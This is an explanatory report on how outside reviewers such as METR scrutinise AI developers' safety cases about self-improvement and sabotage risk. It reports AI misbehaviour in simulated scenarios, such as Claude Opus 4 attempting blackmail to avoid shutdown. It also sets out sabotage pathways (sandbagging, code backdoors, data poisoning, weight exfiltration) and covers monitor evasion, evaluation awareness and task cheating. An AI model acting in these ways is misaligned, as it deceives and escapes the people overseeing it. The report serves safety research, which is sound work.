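# External review and red-teaming of AI developers' self-improvement safety cases

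## What a self-improvement safety case claims, and who checks it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the building. Models already routinely help researchers at the leading AI companies with experiments, algorithms and code. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the present pace of progress to lead to systems that take a growing part in developing their successors. Models cannot yet build a successor without human intervention, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that they could soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

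The worry is partly about speed. OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct research that AI systems increasingly carry out, and may lose practical control over how AI develops (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Anthropic told prospective investors that its use of AI might let it develop models faster than it can build and test safety measures (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch). Faster AI research would also bring forward other dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, and leave less time to prepare for them.

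A second worry is that a model working inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to decide whether those successors are safe. An ordinary user's chatbot never gets these opportunities. Sabotage risk is the possibility that a model's own misaligned actions (actions in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

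Developers answer these worries with safety cases, which engineers in nuclear power and on the railways used long before AI companies did. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, based on evidence and on assumptions that link the evidence to the claim. In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its new model cannot do the work of its research engineers. As evidence, it reports that the model finished only a fifth of a set of week-long engineering tasks, and that no one in a staff survey thought it could replace a junior colleague. The argument assumes that the tasks are easier than the real job, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. If any of those assumptions is false, the low score no longer supports the claim.

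A self-improvement safety case covers the risks of AI systems speeding up, automating or sabotaging the development of further AI systems. Anthropic publishes its version as a risk report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced by November of that year.

### "It cannot" and "it can, but the risk is low"

Developers make two kinds of claim in self-improvement safety cases. One is an inability claim, that the model cannot yet automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The other is a safeguards claim, that the model can help with this research, perhaps a great deal, but its alignment, the monitoring of its work and the security around it keep the risk low.

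Developers' safety cases tend to rely first on a model's inability to cause harm, then on safeguards as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes this progression for sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the case may be simple and rely heavily on what the model cannot do. Once the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to use some mixture of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

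Anthropic's record shows why a company might make that move before it has to. In February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its argument would no longer rest on those assessments alone.

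An inability claim is only as reliable as the tests and surveys behind it. Tests can understate a model's ability. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting risk of underestimation was low, but this kind of error can make a capable model look safe. Tests can also be too hard to register a dangerous level of ability, or so easy that every model passes, which gives no warning as the threshold approaches. Surveys record what staff believe about their own productivity. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster AI itself is advancing, since doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress.

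A safeguards claim is more likely to fail because of something nobody has noticed. The model may have misaligned goals that the tests did not reveal. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this worse, because good behaviour in tests may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in actual use. The safeguards may also have gaps, such as a tool that no monitor covers or a permission that lets a model approve its own code. Anthropic argues that by the time models could automate research, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and a careful analyst would have to consider the possibility that the models had manipulated key evidence.

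A reviewer can challenge an inability claim by building a better test. To check a safeguards claim, the reviewer usually needs to examine the developer's systems in operation.

### The thresholds, and the review each policy requires

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument. All three developers considered here have a threshold for AI research, but they define it differently.

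Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, contains its current definition of the threshold, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

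"Double" here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Because such gains multiply, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain.

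The July revision also settled how the threshold treats AI assistance that only offsets a slowdown, which matters to anyone checking the claim. AI research acceleration usually means the rate of AI progress divided by the rate expected without AI assistance. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace as other sources of improvement diminished, but AI assistance kept it level. Acceleration in the usual sense is then 2x, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that a steady overall pace is a strong argument for expecting more of the same and little sign of runaway progress. This choice is defensible, because the company wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement, but it means a developer can depend on AI for half its progress and remain below the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize",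 and it had already revised the wording in April.

Anthropic has not designated any current model as over the threshold, according to UA.News. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request a review. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

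In a full review, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comment must assess the redactions, the strength of the reasoning and whether the report contains enough information. It must also say where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risk further. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the reviewer has no veto. If the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already impose, its board and the Trust must also approve the report.

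The trigger is the weak point because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company has sought more scrutiny than its rules require, though it could stop doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) records that by October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had worked with the company on several reviews of its risk reports.

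OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained over several months.

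OpenAI's standing review is internal. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on the protections. The group then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Third parties test capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it, so the April 2025 text allows for outside review but does not guarantee it. These terms may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

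Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0 of September 2025, sets two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company commits to reviewing a safety case before it launches a model that has reached either threshold, or uses one at large scale inside Google. Google DeepMind conducts these reviews itself and may involve outside evaluators, but the framework does not require their agreement to go ahead.

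These thresholds measure different things. A model that gave every researcher a good engineering assistant would reach OpenAI's High level but could still fall far short of doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Saying that a model is "below the self-improvement threshold" therefore means little unless readers know whose threshold it is and which version. None of the three policies requires an outsider's approval before a developer proceeds. Both Pachocki and Amodei have suggested that voluntary arrangements may not be enough. Pachocki raised the possibility of mandated standards with third-party auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

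### The reviewers and their methods

A developer that judges its own safety case stands to lose revenue and fall behind its competitors if it finds the case inadequate. Yet its staff choose the tests, interpret ambiguous results and decide how much doubt to accept.

The closest check on a developer's safety claims is an internal stress-testing team that looks for faults in them. Its members may know the systems well and can see material the company would never share outside, but they work for the company whose reasoning they criticise. Anthropic's policy requires internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis of each risk report. This feedback goes to the executives who approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Trust.

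Among independent evaluators, METR has built its own task suites for measuring whether models can carry out AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. One reason Anthropic gives for using such organisations is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead shows the material to outsiders who can report their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes concern among researchers that developers could also sway reviews by restricting publication and controlling access.

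The remaining group is government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They answer to a state and have no product to sell. They can also draw on classified knowledge, which is most useful for assessing weapons risks and less useful for judging whether a model speeds up research.

These reviewers also differ in what they do. Some look for flaws in the developer's argument, and some run their own tests. Others red-team, which means they deliberately try to make a safeguard or safety claim fail to find its weaknesses. For example, a red team might instruct a model to insert a hidden fault into training code and see whether the monitoring detects it.

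The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first purpose is confirmation, in which the assessor stays within the developer's approach and checks whether it holds up. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, which is worthwhile when a model has narrowly missed a threshold for autonomous AI research, or may ask whether the tests measure what they should. The assessor may also carry out a "holistic review", following the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Safety case analysis is a review of this kind. The faults it finds are often faults of logic, such as treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or citing the favourable results and dismissing the others.

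Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents has limits. Documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress, and a review captures only one moment in a system that keeps changing. These limits matter more for a safeguards claim than for an inability claim, because a reviewer can tell from the documents that a survey had too few respondents but is unlikely to learn from them that a monitor misses a certain class of actions.

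In the Forum's scheme, assessments that use different methods from the developer's serve the purpose of robustness. They include open-ended assessment, in which outsiders design and run their own evaluations, and adversarial testing, the Forum's term for red-teaming. A conclusion deserves more confidence if two parties reach it by different methods. However, the work is expensive, and few people have the necessary combination of skills. If a red team fails to break a safeguard, that also shows only that this team did not find a way to break it with the skills and time it had.

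The Forum's remaining category, supplementation, covers outside experts who add knowledge or capacity to the developer's own assessment. A biologist who helps design a test of weapons knowledge makes a useful contribution to the safety case but has not checked it. Readers can easily miss this distinction when a developer announces that external experts took part in its safety testing.

Assessors' access limits what they can check. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving them only the minimum information their task requires, to protect trade secrets and security. Anthropic has since stated a more ambitious aim, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. Assessors given only the minimum information may still catch a bad inference or a test that is too easy, but to find out whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts,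 they would need to see the logs and question the staff who handle the alerts.

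## Anthropic's sabotage reports, read by its own stress-testing team and by METR

In October 2025, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report that its policy did not yet require. The policy required one only for models that had crossed the company's AI research threshold, and Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4, released that May, had not. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice in writing this kind of safety case and having others review it, so that the company could find problems before a real decision depended on one.

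*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first sabotage report as the first document from a leading AI developer that could reasonably count as a safety case about losing control of a misaligned model. The work took about six months, much of it spent asking staff who would notice if a model misbehaved, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond.

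Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. The conclusion also covers Claude Opus 4.1, a closely related model, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which were Anthropic's newest models when it published the report. Both showed more evaluation awareness than Opus 4, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable, so the argument would have needed revision to cover them.

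### The argument for Claude Opus 4

According to Bowman, Anthropic had once hoped to build a safety case from three independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None of these was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, models could already do considerable damage by simple means. Tests could not rule out a rare conversation that made a model act out of character. No leading developer, Anthropic included, had enough monitoring to make the third argument compelling. Anthropic therefore combined partial evidence for each, and warned that a serious weakening of any part could substantially increase the risk.

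Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The model made clear errors in long software tasks and in two- and three-digit arithmetic, and it called functions that did not exist. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to be faking these weaknesses, because the company had trained it hard to be more reliable and the results fitted a gradual trend across earlier models.

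Anthropic also claimed that on complex tasks Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. Three tests supported this:

- SHADE-Arena gives a model an innocent main task and a harmful side task, which it must complete without alerting a monitor. When Opus 4 used extended thinking, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, it could not stop mentioning the side task.
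- Another test asked the model to do machine-learning research badly on purpose without a weaker monitor noticing. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Opus 4 generally either sabotaged the work obviously enough to be catchable or did it adequately.
- In the last test, the model had to sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It performed extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use.

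Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might noticeably raise these scores.

The remaining claim was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic had audited the model before release with well over a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing, and had found no coherent hidden goals. But it had found some alarming behaviour. In extreme simulated scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, though it nearly always openly described what it was doing. Anthropic read these episodes as reactions to unusual situations and saw no sign of a lasting goal behind them.

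Anthropic thought evaluation awareness was unlikely to have distorted the audit. Opus 4 would have had to recognize that hundreds of environments were simulated without once revealing this in writing, and the concealment tests suggested it could not do that. Much of the case therefore depended on Opus 4 being unable to conceal its reasoning, because the audit and the monitoring would both be much weaker evidence if it could.

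### Nine pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine pathways, each an intermediate event that could set up a later catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. A pathway is less worrying if it needs difficult actions and the model is clumsy, or if it needs constant misbehaviour and the model has no lasting bad goals. The table gives Anthropic's ratings, including how much reassurance it drew from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and from monitoring.

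| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Reassurance from lack of dangerous goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors for future misaligned models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate on both counts | Strong | Moderate |
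| Leaks that damage the developer | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its own weights out and running independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| A lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Research sabotage at other large AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

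Five of these pathways directly concern AI research inside Anthropic: the two kinds of sabotage of safety research, backdoors, poisoned training data and unauthorised deployment. Claude's ordinary work gives it opportunities for such sabotage. Anthropic wrote in a later post that its existing models generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on its systems and help assess whether new models are aligned.

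A model that sandbagged widely could write slow or buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas and misdiagnose faults, and each failure would look like ordinary incompetence. Monitoring offers little protection, because a model may not need to write down a plan before doing a simple task badly. Anthropic relied mainly on the model having no lasting bad goals, and also on people taking part in every critical stage of the research. It thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard. Tripling that time would still seriously delay safety work in a fast-moving field, and Anthropic expected human involvement to offer less protection as it automated more of the research.

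Targeted sabotage would take fewer actions but better judgement. The model would have to find an experiment with a very important result, reverse that result and avoid having anyone else check it. Anthropic's researchers try not to rely too heavily on a single result, and the company thought that catching even a small share of attempts would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

For this pathway to work, Opus 4 would have to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness in software, that later models could find easily but Anthropic's staff could not. Poisoned training data could have a more lasting effect, since it might give a successor a misaligned goal. Opus 4 would have to insert enough bad data to change its successor without any single example looking suspicious. Anthropic ran automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff spot-checked the data by hand.

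In the last of the five scenarios, Opus 4 would start an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers and keep it running. Anthropic counted on the model's limited skill with the company's internal systems, and on high demand for the specialised chips, which makes it likely that someone would ask who was using them.

Anthropic considered leaks the least well-mitigated pathway, because a model with access to confidential documents would need little skill to post them online. Anthropic counted leaks as a route to catastrophe because it assumed that its own success makes AI safer overall. A reader who rejects that assumption can drop this pathway without affecting the others.

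Anthropic also listed improvements it had yet to make, including an automated monitor that would cover most internal use and could stop a model in rare cases. It estimated that this monitor could cut the risk more than tenfold. At the time, its monitoring covered a large majority of internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, but had gaps elsewhere, particularly for experimental agents. The "very low" verdict therefore depended heavily on Opus 4's weaknesses, which were likely to disappear in later models.

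### The internal review

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader linked its work to the internal review that the company's scaling policy requires. The team could see the same information as the authors, including every redacted passage. Bowman said the team checked the facts in the report and did its own analysis of many of the results.

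Anthropic's stress-testing team agreed with the report's conclusion but disagreed with some of the framing, according to Bowman. Bowman and colleagues write that both the team and METR doubted parts of the argument or evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. The report's authors largely agreed with the two reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

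The team had already written an internal assessment of the evidence that Opus 4 fell below Anthropic's autonomy threshold, and Anthropic gave that assessment to METR as well.

### METR's review

METR began its formal review on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic sent it a full draft with the proposed redactions marked. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied the draft internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it used to place Opus 4 below the autonomy threshold. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

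METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. Two of them were that training had not deliberately suppressed an ability the tests were meant to measure, and that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them, as a check against misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, but the arrangement gave Anthropic a reason to answer carefully.

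The question about penalised reasoning led to the most important correction in the exercise. Suppose a training process lowers a model's score whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model may stop cheating, or it may only stop mentioning it. Anyone who later checks its reasoning for bad intent will find fewer signs of it, even if the intent remains.

Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this sort on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The company revised parts of the report and acknowledged that it had discovered internal miscommunications on the subject only because of METR's questions. It also moved away from such training in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and said that working with METR had helped speed up the change.

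METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. It rated each of its objections minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably overturn the conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new, and no critical ones.

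METR disagreed most with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had tested concealment on complex tasks, but used the results to argue that the model could not conceal a bad goal or recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning. METR pointed out that these might be simple tasks. A model might learn during training to avoid certain subjects out of habit, without reasoning about it, and then its written reasoning would reveal nothing. The discovery about training pressure made this more plausible.

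METR raised evaluation awareness as a separate significant issue because, if Opus 4 could recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, Anthropic had overstated how firmly it could rule out that such awareness had distorted its audit. In Anthropic's automated audit, the model showed clear written signs of suspecting a test in about 5% of conversations, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour when it did. But that comparison misses any conversation in which the model recognised the test without writing that it had. METR still thought significant hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

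The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained its ratings of how complex the model's actions would have to be in two of the research pathways, targeted sabotage and poisoned training data. The difficulty depends on Anthropic's own precautions, and without any, current models might conceivably manage such sabotage. METR also thought Anthropic had focused too much on how far a model could slow down experiments. A model that helps decide which experiments a team runs could do similar damage by steering the research in the wrong direction.

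Some of METR's minor objections concerned reassuring evidence. Anthropic's auditors had succeeded in exercises with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that others can practise finding the fault. METR replied that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so success was little evidence that the auditors could find rarer or subtler ones. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little from hiding its abilities, since staff would then trust it with less. METR disagreed, because such a model might prefer to hide them, mislead researchers about the general trend and wait for a better opportunity.

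METR found the redactions justified. They covered information that competitors could plausibly use, such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had withheld about the increase in computing power between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, because the argument that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap relied on that information. The final version states that METR saw an estimate, but METR could not directly verify the figure.

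### What each group caught

Ziegler and Hubinger's internal team and METR reached the same overall judgement with different access to evidence. The internal team could analyse results itself inside the company, while METR had to request most of its evidence and accept what Anthropic told it about matters such as computing power.

Yet the one factual error that Anthropic publicly credits a reviewer with bringing to light emerged through METR's questions, even though the internal team had access to the same information as the authors. An outsider who does not know how a company trains its models has to ask, whereas employees may never ask because they think they already know. METR also asked for answers in a form that employees could check. This is one example from one review, but it suggests that the quality of the questions can matter as much as the amount of access. Finding the error also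 depended on Anthropic's good faith, since the company investigated its own training and reported a result that weakened its case.

### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and came out soon after the model's launch in February 2026. The previous report had been a trial run, but by then the company had promised to produce such reports. Anthropic gave its stress-testing team access to the redacted text and promised the same access to some external reviewers.

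The argument had changed along with the model. Anthropic no longer listed unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes among its main claims. It now made four:

- its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals;
- its alignment tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6;
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests;
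- its limited ability to reason without visible traces and to carry out complex long-term plans, together with monitoring and security, made ambitious sabotage very difficult.

Anthropic also reduced the pathways from nine to eight, dropping leaks, which it had considered the least well mitigated in the pilot.

METR wrote two reviews because Anthropic revised the report. One covers the version of February 11, 2026, and the other covers a revision that Anthropic sent to METR on March 3. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in content, though perhaps not word for word, and promised to publish another review if further changes affected its opinions. It recommends the February review to readers because that review records METR's judgement of the report as first received.

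METR's two reviews differ more in the text examined than in the access METR had. For both the February and March reviews, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the internal stress-testing review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews lets readers judge how strong the case was before outside criticism, which they could not have done if METR had reviewed only the revised text.

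METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the February version, accepts all five redactions. Anthropic withheld four passages to protect intellectual property, though METR thought one of them was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic redacted the fifth for public safety, and METR would have listed operational security as a reason too. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but the redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

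Private correspondence had more effect. METR downgraded or removed some objections after Anthropic sent it information that is not in the report. In one case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then described a human review and further scans, and disclosed that the original scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. METR reduced the objection to a minor one. Readers can see that METR changed its mind but cannot examine all the evidence that persuaded it. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out, so its approval of the redactions covers only the five marked passages.

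### Tests that the model may recognise

METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But its main disagreement now centred on evaluation awareness, which had previously been one of three significant issues. Anthropic relied on simulated scenarios, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. It had not analysed in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised that these scenarios were simulated, or whether this changed the model's behaviour.

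Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 500 situations that it believes are real. If it believes all 1,000 of a developer's tests are real, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 86% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If it recognises 950 of them as tests and behaves well in those, the developer would still report 1,000 tests, but only 50 could reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing one would fall to about 10%.

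Internal and external testing had also found low-severity misbehaviour, including cheating on tasks, and the alignment assessment had missed some of it. These incidents gave METR the impression that similar behaviours might remain undetected, though it did not consider the incidents strong signs of a coherent dangerous goal. METR also noticed that Opus 4.6 often excused unfinished work in its reasoning, for example by calling a flawed result "directionally correct". It thought this habit weighed somewhat against Anthropic's statement that it knew of no apparent attempt by the model to mislead a monitor that could read its reasoning.

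These doubts mattered most for the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the tests. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain", while it agreed or mostly agreed with every other claim in the review. It also found significant weaknesses in the reasoning about three pathways: widespread sandbagging, poisoned training data and distorted government decisions. The pilot report had treated the model's lack of dangerous goals as strong reassurance about the same three pathways, so doubts about the alignment evidence would weaken the argument most there. Two of the three concern AI research inside the developer.

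Anthropic's other arguments about the model's goals did not fill the gap. Anthropic had argued that bad goals would most likely come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR replied that bad goals could plausibly arise in other stages too. Anthropic had also cited Opus 4.6's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but METR thought scale and training had changed too much for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one.

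### How much Opus 4.6 could do

In the pilot review, METR had weighed its worries about hidden misalignment against the model's very limited abilities. Its other major objection to the Opus 4.6 report was that Anthropic offered little evidence that such limits still applied. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. Anthropic had also made few testable predictions about long tasks, and it had not used strong methods, such as further training, to find out how well the model could conceal its actions.

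The contrast with Opus 4 was sharpest in SHADE-Arena, where the older model could not keep its side task out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so, and called this concerning. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

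METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new feats. This is reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing after release, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model or, usually earlier, whether to let the model work on internal research. Public use also reveals little about sabotage that a model would attempt only inside an AI company.

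METR mostly agreed that the risk would also be low for the near-future models that Anthropic wanted the report to cover. It asked Anthropic to limit this claim to the case where no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, a condition that the pilot report had included. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it later found a "very low" risk claim in Anthropic's argument about automated research to be unsupported.

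It also accepted that monitoring and security would make ambitious sabotage very difficult for this model, though it had significant reservations about the reasoning. In a separate three-week exercise, METR red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them, and none severely undermined the report's major claims.

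## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, reviewed from outside

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini models inside the company, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 had combined partial evidence about the model's abilities, its goals and the monitoring around it. Google DeepMind relied mainly on Gemini's inability, so it did not have to prove that the model had no dangerous goals, which is harder.

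Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues published an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument in April 2026, titled *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found the case unusually explicit compared with most of what AI developers publish, but with important gaps if the company meant to base a deployment decision on it. They worked almost entirely from published documents, whereas METR had been able to question Anthropic's staff.

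### From test scores to a safety claim

Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around oversight. The company then argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities at the required level and so could not cause such harm.

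Google DeepMind bases its claim about how much stealth a model needs on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

The claim that Gemini lacks the capabilities needed for scheming rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that could work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the agent can write at a time, and the agent can finish its task only if it notices and changes the limit.

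Low scores on these tests support the safety claim only if several assumptions hold. The tests must resemble real scheming, and the model must have performed as well as it can on them. The scores must also hold for Gemini as staff actually use it, with tools and access to company systems. Google must also oversee Gemini at least as well as it oversees its employees.

The case matters for AI research because it applies to a model that the developer uses internally. It covers sabotage of code, research and decisions, all of which a model could attempt while helping to build its successors. If the argument holds, Google DeepMind can give Gemini such work without first establishing the model's goals.

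Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later applied the same reasoning to a newer model. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it could significantly undermine human control. Outside testers had found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

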